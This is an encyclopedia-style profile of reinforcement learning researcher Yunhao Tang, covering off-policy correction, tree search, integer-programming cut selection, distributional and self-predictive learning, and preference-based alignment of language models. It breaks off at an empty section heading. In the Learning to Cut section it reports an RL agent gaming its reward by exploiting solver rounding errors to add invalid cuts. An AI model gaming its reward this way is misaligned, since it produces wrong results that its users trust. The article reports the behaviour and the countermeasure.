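# Yunhao Tang: career and research in reinforcement learning and language model alignment

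## Columbia and the DeepMind Paris internships, up to 2021

Yunhao (Robin) Tang is a researcher in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Tang received a PhD from Columbia University in 2021, spent a few years at DeepMind, and then worked on Meta's Llama models and at the French company Mistral. According to Tang's personal site, Tang is now a member of technical staff on the pre-training team at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Much of Tang's published work is about how a system can learn from data produced by an older or different version of itself.

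Tang studied physics, according to the site, before spending five years at Columbia, and looks back on those years in the doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021). Tang's advisor, Shipra Agrawal, a specialist in optimization and online learning, introduced Tang to RL and left plenty of room for Tang's own interests. Yuri Faenza, Christian Kroer, Daniel Russo and Michal Valko sat on the committee. Tang also thanks Krzysztof Choromanski, an early mentor, whose "K-lab" included Jack Parker-Holder and Aldo Pacchiano.

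In the acknowledgements, Tang singles out five months at DeepMind Paris under Rémi Munos as an opportunity that "helped shape my research landscape". Tang mentions more than one internship and thanks colleagues in London and Paris. Munos and Valko remained regular co-authors long after the degree.

The thesis is based on three papers, all from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Selected Publications*, Tang also lists two other papers from those years, a solo paper on self-imitation learning and one with Alp Kucukelbir on learning to reach goals.

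### Policies, corrections and KL divergence

The thesis uses the video game Pong as its running example. A state is a screenshot, an action is a movement of the paddle, and the reward is whatever the player scores at that moment. A policy is the player's strategy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. The value function of a policy is the total reward a player can expect from a given state by following that policy, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The Q-function, $Q(x,a)$, is the same expected total when the player first takes action $a$ in state $x$ and then follows the policy.

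On-policy learning uses data from the current policy, while off-policy learning uses data from another policy or an older one. Off-policy learning is hard to avoid in large systems, where hundreds of "actor" machines play the game while a central "learner" updates the policy. By the time a game reaches the learner, the policy that played it is already out of date.

The standard remedy is to reweight the data. Suppose the old policy picks two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one picks them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The correction ratios, new over old, are 0.5 and 3. If the actions earn rewards of 1 and 2, the old policy averages 1.2 and the new one would average 1.6. Weighting each old sample by its ratio gives the new policy's average, 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.6, without running the new policy. The estimate is noisier, though, because a fifth of the samples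 now count triple.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another: $\mathrm{KL}[p,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero when the two are the same, and it depends on the direction. In the example, it is about 0.33 from old to new and about 0.38 from new to old. Many RL methods subtract a KL penalty from the expected reward when they update a policy. According to the thesis, this is because the Q-values are only estimates, and a policy that switches immediately to the actions with the highest estimates will follow the errors in them.

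### Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization

The ratios multiply over the many steps of a game. If the old policy picked the rare action three times in a row, that stretch of play gets a weight of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. After ten such steps the weight is 59,049. Weights this large make full correction close to useless in practice, even though it is right on average.

*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020), written while Tang was an intern at DeepMind, introduced a series of approximations that range from no correction to full correction. The method writes each ratio as 1 plus a gap. If three steps each have a ratio of 3, their product is (1 + 2)³, which expands to 1 + 6 + 12 + 8. Stopping at order zero gives 1, at first order 7, and at second order 19, while the complete sum is 27. Each higher order allows one more correction to interact with the others.

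They applied the same expansion to the objective of RL itself. Write $\mu$ for the old (behaviour) policy, $\pi$ for the new (target) policy and $\rho = \pi(a|x)/\mu(a|x)$ for the correction ratio. Leaving out constants, the first-order term is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\rho-1)\,Q^\mu(x,a)\big].$$

This expression was already well known as the objective behind trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two widely used algorithms that keep each new policy close to the last one. The first-order term evaluates a change at one step as if the player returned to the old policy immediately afterwards. The second-order term multiplies the gaps between the new and old policies at two different steps in the same game and weights the product by the Q-value at the later step, so it captures cases where a change at one step helps because of another change later.

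Tang and colleagues also proved that stopping at order $K$ gives the same estimate as applying $Q(\lambda)$, an existing off-policy method, $K$ times with $\lambda = 1$. This showed a mathematical link between limiting the size of updates and correcting for stale data, which had looked like separate lines of work.

The convergence guarantee holds only when the total shift in probability at every state stays below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.01 at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the policy-based Atari experiments. The shift in the two-action example is 0.8. The authors did not enforce an explicit limit in their large-scale second-order runs, arguing that large distributed systems are stable enough without one, so the evidence that the method works in practice is experimental.

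The experiments covered 57 Atari games. With actors and learner on a single machine, where the data is nearly on-policy, the first-order correction brought the largest gain, and the second-order term added a clear further gain over 400 million frames. A second set of experiments spread 512 actors across machines, deliberately delayed the updates, and added V-trace, an established correction that caps the ratios, to the comparison. The methods performed about equally with short delays. All of them got worse when the delays were severe, but the second-order version declined least. In Breakout, V-trace's score fell from 551 to 71, the first-order version's from 580 to 298, and the second-order version's from 637 to 387. In Centipede, however, V-trace outscored the second-order version under severe delays, 8,847 to 6,924.

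Results were weaker for R2D2, an agent that learns Q-values instead of an explicit policy. The second-order term helped only slightly, and only when scaled to a fifth of its full weight. A deliberately biased method that skips the correction still did better than the principled methods.

### Tree search as policy optimization

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, looks ahead before each move with Monte-Carlo tree search. It runs a number of simulated continuations, and at each branching point it follows the action with the highest value of

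$$Q(x,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a|x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(x,a)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the neural network's first guess, $N$ the number of visits to this point so far, $n(x,a)$ the number of those visits that went to action $a$, and $c$ a constant. The formula favours actions that look good or that the search has rarely tried. Afterwards the program acts in proportion to the visit counts and trains its network to predict them. Engineers had designed the formula by hand, and nobody had a full account of why it worked so well.

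Grill, Altché, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied one. Jean-Bastien Grill, Florent Altché and Tang share first authorship. They defined a target policy $\bar\pi$ as the distribution $y$ that maximizes

$$\mathbf{q}^\top y - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta, y],$$

that is, the expected search value minus a penalty for leaving the network's guess. They then proved that the action AlphaZero picks next is always the one whose extra visit would raise this objective fastest. The visit counts are chasing $\bar\pi$, one whole visit at a time.

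The exact solution is $\bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)/(\alpha - q_a)$, where $\alpha$ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the search estimates the second action's value to be 0.5 higher, the formula gives 0.4 and 0.6 with $\lambda_N = 0.3$, and roughly 0.15 and 0.85 with $\lambda_N = 0.1$. Since $\lambda_N$ shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, a longer search puts more weight on the search's value estimates and less on the network's probabilities.

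The exact answer, $\bar\pi$, is easy to compute, while counts approximate it very coarsely when simulations are few. For a fixed target, the paper bounds the largest error by $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulations. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the bound is 0.74 after 5 simulations and 0.25 after 50. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with $\bar\pi$ in acting, searching, and training the network. They called the combination ALL, and the thesis renames it POZero.

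The tests compared ALL with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which plans using a learned model of the game. On Ms Pacman, ALL finished slightly ahead at 50 simulations per move, while at 5 simulations it learned faster and finished well ahead. The gap mostly closed from about 24 simulations. The gain came mainly from the better training target at the low budget and from the better search at the high budget. Results on four simulated-robot tasks were consistent with this. In the paper's table of final scores, ALL leads clearly on only one, a running task (644 to 533), and the other three are within 16 points either way.

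The MuZero baseline was scaled down, with smaller networks and far less hardware than the original, so these results don't show what would happen at full scale. But the authors tuned the settings for MuZero and reused them unchanged for their own variant, which if anything favours the baseline. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) cites the paper alongside the original AlphaZero and MuZero papers.

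### Learning to Cut

The last paper in the thesis, which was the first to appear, applies RL to a problem from operations research, Tang's home discipline at Columbia. An integer program is the problem of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints, when quantities such as trucks, shifts or machines must be whole numbers. Dropping the whole-number requirement makes the problem easy, but the answer may be two and a half trucks. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that excludes this fractional answer but keeps every whole-number one. Solvers add a cut, solve again, and repeat. Ralph Gomory's classic method generates one candidate cut for every fractional variable, and choosing well among them saves a lot of computation.

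Tang, Agrawal and Faenza (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Integer Programming*, turned that choice into an RL problem:

- **State:** the current constraints, the cost function, the current fractional solution and the candidate cuts.
- **Action:** one of the candidates.
- **Reward:** the amount by which the new cut raises the optimal cost of the relaxed problem, which starts out too low.

A neural network scores each candidate against all the constraints already present. Training used evolution strategies, which add random noise to the network's parameters, test each noisy copy, and move the parameters towards the copies that did best. The agent can practise on problems without being given their solutions, and 30 problems per class were enough for the small and medium sizes.

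They compared the agent with four human-designed rules: pick at random, pick the most fractional variable, pick the most fractional after normalization, or take the first in order, as Gomory did. The table compares the agent's average with the best of the four in each case. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between the first relaxed optimum and the true optimum that the cuts removed.

| Problem class | Cuts needed, small problems (agent / best rule) | Gap closed, medium problems, 50 cuts | Gap closed, large problems, 250 cuts |
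|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 14 / 34 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.11 / 0.05 |
| Production planning | 10 / 44 | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.38 |
| Binary packing | 22 / 81 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| Maximum cut | 13 / 47 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

The advantage was large on small and medium problems. On large ones, it nearly vanished for maximum cut, and for packing neither the agent nor the methods it was compared with made much progress. Some of the learning transferred between problem classes. An agent trained on small packing problems did about as well on maximum-cut problems ten times the size as one trained on maximum cut.

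The agent also learned to exploit rounding errors in the solver, which sometimes produce an invalid cut, one that removes the true optimum. Because the agent was rewarded for raising the objective value, it had an incentive to add such cuts. Without countermeasures, it did so in up to 20% of instances for some problems. Tang and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and added a stopping rule at test time, which ends the run once the last five cuts have made almost no progress. This eliminated invalid cuts in all the tasks they reported.

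Commercial solvers combine cutting with branching, which splits a problem into smaller ones. In a simple branch-and-cut program written for the study, the agent closed 99% of the gap on large planning problems, against 65% for the best human-designed rule. Choosing cuts with a neural network also added little running time. On the large problems where a comparison was possible, the human-designed rules took 95% to 370% as long as the agent. But the program lacked the many extra heuristics of a commercial solver, so the experiments don't show how much such a solver would gain from the agent.

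According to Agrawal's page, the work won the most popular poster award and an honourable mention for best paper at MIP 2020, a workshop on mixed integer programming. A later survey, *Machine Learning for Cutting Planes in Integer Programming* (2023), credits Tang, Agrawal and Faenza with the first experimental test of any learning method for choosing cuts, and adds that many recent papers outperform theirs. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) describes two successors that changed the training signal. One rewards the reduction in total running time, which is what a solver's users care about. The other learns to imitate a slow but accurate rule that tries every candidate cut before choosing.

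## Reinforcement learning theory with DeepMind colleagues, 2021 to 2023

After Columbia, Tang became a research scientist at DeepMind in London, according to Agrawal's list of former students. Tang joined between early 2021, when a preprint listed Tang's affiliation as Columbia, and July 2022, when another listed DeepMind. Tang's personal site mentions working with Munos in the London and Paris offices but gives no dates.

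dblp's *Yunhao Tang*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists ten papers by Tang and co-authors at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) alone. Tang was first author of four.

### Five collaborators

Munos co-wrote most of Tang's papers on RL theory. Tang led their two-author paper *Towards a better understanding of representation dynamics under TD-learning* (2023), which studies how value learning shapes a network's internal features. Tang also led a paper with Munos, Rowland and Valko, *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* (2023), which proposes a method that needs less data than Q-learning.

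Tang's work with Michal Valko was still mainly on off-policy learning. Tang led *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) and *Marginalized Operators for Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022), both with Munos, Rowland and Valko. Tang and Tadashi Kozuno jointly led *DoMo-AC* (2023), which presents an algorithm that looks several steps ahead both when evaluating a policy and when improving it. Tang and Valko also contributed to two exploration papers led by Daniil Tiapkin.

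Mark Rowland and Tang first wrote together in 2019, on estimating distances between probability distributions. At DeepMind, Rowland led two papers on quantile temporal-difference learning, which estimates the median and other quantiles of the possible returns. One contains the first proof that the method converges, and the other shows that it can be more accurate than ordinary methods even at predicting the mean.

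Will Dabney worked with Tang on return distributions and representations, in papers led by others, usually Tang or Rowland. Yash Chandak led one of them, *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2023). Bilal Piot's work with Tang in this period was mostly about representations. Zhaohan Daniel Guo, Piot and several others shared the lead on *BYOL-Explore* (2022), in which an agent seeks out situations where it wrongly predicts its own future internal state. Pierre Richemond led *The Edge of Orthogonality* (2023), on a related method. Piot and Tang later worked together on language model alignment.

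### Peng's Q(λ)

Much of Tang's earlier work was about correcting for stale data. In *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kozuno, Tang and colleagues asked why agents often do well without any correction. Kozuno and Tang share first authorship.

A learner can update its estimate of an action's value after one step, using the reward it just received plus its current estimate for the next state. Or it can add up the rewards from several steps first, which spreads information about a distant reward much faster. But those rewards come from following the old behaviour policy, so the off-policy problem returns.

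Retrace, which Munos and others introduced in 2016, deals with this by reducing the weight of later steps when the new policy would have been unlikely to take the same actions. They proved that "conservative" methods of this type converge to the optimal values. Non-conservative methods, which skip this reduction, had few guarantees but tended to perform better in large experiments.

Peng's Q(λ), a non-conservative method from 1994, takes a weighted average of the $n$-step targets for every $n$. The $n$-step target gets a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, so a larger $\lambda$ shifts weight toward targets that use more steps.

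Suppose first that the behaviour policy $\mu$ never changes. Kozuno and colleagues proved that the method still converges, but to the Q-function of the best policy of the form $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\pi$, which copies the old policy a fraction $\lambda$ of the time. The remaining error shrinks at each update by a factor of

$$\beta = \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, halving the error takes about 69 updates at $\lambda=0$ and about 7 at $\lambda=0.9$. But a larger $\lambda$ adds bias. At $\lambda=0.9$, the method ends up evaluating a policy that takes nine-tenths of its actions from the old one. A larger $\lambda$ also makes the method less sensitive to errors in individual updates. The bound on their effect is 100 times smaller at $\lambda=1$ than at $\lambda=0$, but at $\lambda=1$ the method only estimates how good the old policy was.

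In real training, the behaviour policy does change, because the agent keeps collecting data with newer policies. The paper models this as

$$\mu_k = \alpha\pi_k + (1-\alpha)\mu_{k-1},$$

where $\pi_k$ always picks the action with the highest current estimate. If $\alpha$ is at least $1-\lambda$, the method converges to an optimal policy. So skipping the correction can be safe as long as the data keeps up with the learner.

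The theorem doesn't explain why the method is fast, though. The rate it guarantees, $1-\alpha+\alpha\gamma$, is never better than the rate $\gamma$ of one-step updates. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 0.999, so the guaranteed convergence is ten times slower. The evidence that the method is fast with a changing behaviour policy is therefore experimental.

A toy experiment with a fixed behaviour policy shows the trade-off. The agent starts at the top of a binary tree and goes left or right at each level. The leftmost leaf gives a reward of 1, the rightmost gives 0.5, and the others give nothing. The behaviour policy goes right 70% of the time, so in a tree of depth 10 it reaches the leftmost leaf about six times in a million attempts. Retrace and one-step updates found the best policy in trees up to depth 6, while Peng's Q(λ) with $\lambda=1$ deteriorated quickly as the trees grew.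 In deeper trees, only the $\lambda=1$ version learned anything, but the policy it learned led to the leaf with the 0.5 reward.

Kozuno and colleagues also added the method to TD3, an established algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on simulated robots. It consistently ranked first or second on the standard tasks, and on versions with sparse rewards it beat every alternative in the main comparison. Retrace is at a disadvantage in this setting because, when a policy always picks one exact action, the correction ratio for any other action is zero, and Retrace discards everything after that action.

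### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional RL learns how likely each possible return is, while a Q-function learns only the mean. For example, if one action gives a return of +1 or −1 with equal probability and another always gives 0, a Q-function assigns both the same value, but distributional RL can distinguish them. Marc Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51, a well-known distributional agent, in 2017.

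Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that multi-step methods need more than minor changes to work with distributions.

Ordinary multi-step learning adds up temporal difference (TD) errors. A TD error is the gap between the learner's estimate before a step and its revised estimate afterwards:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma Q(x_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(x_t,a_t).$$

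The rewards that the agent collected before step $t$ don't appear, because they would be part of both estimates and cancel.

With distributions, they don't cancel. Say the learner expected a return of exactly 0 from some point on, and then discovers that it faces the fair bet. The ordinary TD error is zero. The distributional error removes a probability of 1 from the return 0 and adds ½ at −1 and ½ at +1. Now suppose the agent had already collected 5 points on the way there. Ignoring discounting, the prediction at the start of the path has to lose probability at 5 and gain it at 4 and 6. The same discovery calls for a different update depending on what the agent earned earlier, so Tang and colleagues call the error path-dependent. In their notation,

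$$\widetilde{\Delta}_{0:t} = (b_{G,\gamma^t})_{\#}\,\Delta_t,$$

which means: take the one-step error $\Delta_t$, multiply all the returns in it by $\gamma^t$, and shift them by $G$, the discounted reward collected before step $t$.

Leaving out the shift causes errors even in a problem with one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.5, where the true return is exactly 2. If the initial estimate is that the return is certainly 0, a correct two-step update changes it to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Without the shift, the update puts a weight of 1 on a return of 1, a weight of 1 on 0.5, and a weight of −1 on 0. The mean is still 1.5, so the error would not show up in a method that tracks only means, but the result is no longer a probability distribution. In ten simulated runs from random starting points, the version without the shift failed to converge to the right answer,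 while the one-step method and the correct multi-step method both succeeded.

Correction ratios have to multiply the probabilities of the rewards, not the rewards themselves. In the earlier two-action example, this turns the old policy's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into the new policy's 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the rewards of 1 and 2 by their ratios instead gives 0.5 and 6, which keeps the average right but includes a reward of 6 that no policy in the example can earn.

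Tang and colleagues defined a distributional version of Retrace and proved that it converges to the true return distribution. In the worst case, it converges at least as fast as the one-step method. The proof gave the first convergence guarantees for multi-step off-policy distributional learning, and it also covered some methods already in use.

On 57 Atari games, using three-step updates, distributional Retrace clearly improved on the one-step agents. It did slightly better than uncorrected updates when added to C51. With QR-DQN, an agent that learns quantiles, its mean score was significantly higher than that of uncorrected updates, and its median was similar. In ordinary value learning, by contrast, uncorrected methods generally do better than Retrace, according to the paper. Each result averages only three runs.

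*Off-policy Distributional Q(λ)* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) then removed the ratios and gave the error at step $t$ a fixed weight of $\lambda^t$. This is useful when the old policy's probabilities were not recorded. According to Tang's publication list, the paper was accepted for the 2026 edition of AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference.

Unlike Peng's Q(λ), this method targets the correct values even when the behaviour policy is fixed, but it is guaranteed to converge to them only if the two policies are close. The total difference between their action probabilities in any state must stay below $(1-\gamma)/(\lambda\gamma)$, a limit much like the one for the Taylor expansion in Tang's thesis. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the limit is about 0.025, while the difference can range from 0 to 2.

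The Atari agent used $\lambda=0.4$ and learned about a policy that was 60% greedy and 40% the old policy. Even if the old policy had picked the greedy action 90% of the time, the difference between the two policies would be 0.12, well over that limit. The limit is conservative because it has to hold in every environment, and Tang and colleagues report that larger values of $\lambda$ often work in practice. Larger values can also fail. In a small random problem with 20 actions, the method beat Retrace when $\lambda$ was well chosen, but it reached a wrong answer when $\lambda$ was 0.7 or higher.

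The method's intermediate estimates can contain negative probabilities before they converge to a proper distribution, and the paper argues that an algorithm has to be able to represent them. The Atari network can't, because its final layer only outputs positive probabilities. It still did somewhat better than the Retrace version of C51 over five runs, but this result supports a heuristic inspired by the theory more than it tests the theory.

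### Self-predictive learning

An agent that sees only screenshots has to compress them into a short list of useful numbers, called a representation. One popular way to learn a representation is to train the network to predict its own next one. If $\Phi(x_t)$ is the representation of the current state and $P$ is the predictor, training reduces

$$\|P(\Phi(x_t)) - \Phi(x_{t+1})\|^2.$$

In self-predictive learning, a network can reduce its error to zero by giving every state the same representation, which means it has learned nothing. In practice, this mostly doesn't happen. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explained why, using a simplified linear model, in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at ICML in 2023.

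The predictor has to learn much faster than the representation, so that it is always close to the best predictor for the current representation. Training also has to treat the target, $\Phi(x_{t+1})$, as fixed, so that the network can reduce the error only by improving its prediction, not by moving the target towards it.

In the proof, the representation is a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state and one column per feature. When the predictor is optimal, the remaining error is perpendicular to all the features, as in any least-squares fit. The update to $\Phi$ is built from that error, so it is perpendicular to them too: $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi = 0$. So $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which determines the lengths of the features and the angles between them, never changes. Features that start out different therefore can't become the same, though they can rotate together.

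This result holds exactly only for infinitely small updates. With realistic learning rates, Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse. They also trained two-feature representations on 100 random problems. When they removed either ingredient, the features began to line up.

A representation that avoids collapse isn't necessarily useful. The second result describes which features are learned, using the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent switches state 90% of the time. If a feature is +1 in A and −1 in B, its average value one step later is −0.8 times its current value, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.8. Patterns with eigenvalues far from zero carry a lot of information about the next state.

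Tang and colleagues proved that self-predictive learning never reduces a particular score. For a set of eigenvectors, this score is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. The score is highest for the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Learning therefore works like principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, applied to the environment's dynamics, and finding eigenvectors this way is called spectral decomposition.

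The proof assumes that all starting states are equally likely, that the features start out perpendicular and of equal length, and that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. Even then, learning can get stuck before it reaches the best features. In random problems without the symmetry assumption, the score usually still rose a lot, though not always steadily or to its maximum.

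They also designed a bidirectional version, which learns a second representation by predicting backwards in time and needs a weaker assumption than symmetry. In a three-state problem designed to make the original method fail, that method barely improved, while the bidirectional version improved steadily. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, the two performed about equally well overall. The bidirectional agent scored higher on some tasks, by as much as 40% of the gap between random play and human performance, and lower on others.

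In practical systems, the predictor usually receives the agent's action as an input, but the main analysis left this out. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which Tang co-authored, analyzes this case. The paper appeared at AISTATS in 2025.

Suppose the two-state world has two actions: "switch", which changes the state 90% of the time, and "stay", which keeps it 90% of the time. The feature that separates A from B has an eigenvalue of −0.8 under "switch" and +0.8 under "stay". If the agent picks actions at random and the predictor doesn't know which, both states are equally likely to come next. The average eigenvalue is 0, so the feature looks useless. If the predictor knows the action, the relevant quantity is the average of the squared eigenvalues, 0.64, so the feature is worth learning. In general,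 the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance across actions, so knowing the action favours features that distinguish one action's effects from another's.

This result needs even stricter assumptions, including that all actions share the same eigenvectors. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the assumptions they adopted from the earlier analysis as "quite strong and impractical". The experiments still mostly support the result. Predictors given the action did better than those without it on three of four Minigrid navigation tasks and two of three classic control problems, and tied on the remaining task in each group. A third version, which learned only the features that distinguish actions, did badly on all four Minigrid tasks.

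## Language model alignment at DeepMind, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, Tang's research moved from game-playing agents to language models. Tang was a core contributor to the post-training of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, from version 1 to 1.5, focusing on tool use and agents. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour and skills after pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict data. Google launched Gemini in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 in March 2024, according to *News*, a page on Tang's site. In *Models*, Tang connects Gemini 1.5's ability to handle very long inputs with tool use and more complex tasks, but gives no further detail.

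Most of Tang's alignment papers from these years build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. The policy here is the language model itself, which gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt a probability. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give every response a score $r(y)$. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. RL then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

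$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this training. The KL penalty, which also appeared in Tang's thesis, discourages the policy from drifting towards responses that the reward model overrates, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the best policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and almost always with $\beta=0.1$.

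### Nash learning

Scores put all responses in a single order, but a group's preferences don't always fit one. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

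Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Tang is one of the paper's nine equal contributors. The goal of training is the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which has the best possible win rate against its toughest opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time. For the cycle above, it gives each response a probability of one third. A policy that always answered A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that always answered C.

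Small changes in the mix of raters also affect the two approaches differently. In an example from the paper, one group always prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, B gets the highest score, so maximizing the score alone produces a model that always answers B. At 36%, 32% and 32%, the model always answers A. The Nash equilibrium only moves from 35% A, 35% B and 30% C to 32%, 32% and 36%. A KL penalty would make the reward-based model's switch less abrupt, but the scores still could not represent the cycle in the raters' preferences.

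A model that trains against itself can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead compares the current policy's responses with those of a blend of the current and reference policies. They proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty. After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the latest policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Nash-MD doesn't need to store earlier policies, which would take a lot of memory for large models. The proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network.

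Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarization, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a standard RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons and a self-play model in 59.2%. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two rely on different learned models, whose quality also affects the result, and because the researchers hadn't tuned each method carefully.

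A 2025 theoretical analysis by Gölz and others, cited in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), found that when raters disagree, Nash learning has the best worst-case "distortion", roughly the average satisfaction lost by learning only from comparisons. Methods based on Bradley–Terry scores can do very badly by this measure.

### One family of preference losses

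RLHF takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate reward model and has to keep generating new responses. Offline preference optimization avoids both by training the policy directly on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. DPO, IPO and SLiC are three such methods, each derived differently. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues showed that the three methods' losses are versions of one formula.

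The best policy for the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward shows that the difference in score between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ equals $\beta\rho$, where

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

This scaled log-ratio gap, $\beta\rho$, starts at zero and grows as training favours the preferred response. For instance, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, $\rho$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Predicting which of two responses a person prefers is an ordinary classification problem, so any standard classification loss can be applied to the gap. The three methods use three of the best-known ones:

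| Method | Loss for a scaled gap $z=\beta\rho$ | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic: $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | Hinge: $\max(0,1-z)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | Squared: $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All three losses push the gap up from 0. Beyond 1, DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart, though more and more weakly, while SLiC stops and IPO pulls the gap back towards 1. This is how a loss without an explicit KL term can still hold the policy near the reference, and $\beta$ determines how near. A scaled gap of 1 means that the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

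If one response wins every comparison, DPO keeps moving towards a policy that always gives that response. Tang and colleagues point out that real preferences are almost never so one-sided, and DPO behaved reasonably well in their experiments.

This restraint still differs from the KL penalty. Close to the reference policy, a smooth loss amounts to a term that favors preferred responses plus a penalty on $\rho^2$. The KL penalty has a gradient of the same form as the $\rho^2$ penalty, but it averages over responses that the current policy generates, while the offline loss averages over pairs in the dataset. Suppose the dataset only compares response A with response B, and the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If a new policy gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the gap $\rho$ between A and B is zero, so the offline penalty is zero, but the KL divergence from the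 reference is 0.19. In a summarization experiment, the two penalties rose and fell together while the policy stayed close to the reference, but this correlation weakened as the policy moved away.

Tang and colleagues then compared six losses, including three that no existing method used. With an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, all six reached a similar best win rate at a similar KL divergence. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ around 1, while the logistic loss needed a larger value, which fits its weaker restraint. Choosing a good $\beta$ therefore mattered more than choosing between DPO, IPO and SLiC. The framework assumes one score per response, so it doesn't solve the problem of cyclic preferences.

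Daniele Calandriello led *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimization* (2024). Munos and colleagues explain that the paper connects the two lines of work by showing that IPO approximates a Nash equilibrium when it trains on newly sampled responses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later proved that this online form of IPO converges, but found a possible source of instability and proposed a more stable version. According to Tang's publication list, Pierre Richemond led another paper from the group, on Direct Reward Optimization, a method for feedback that rates single responses instead of comparing two.

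### Online and offline alignment

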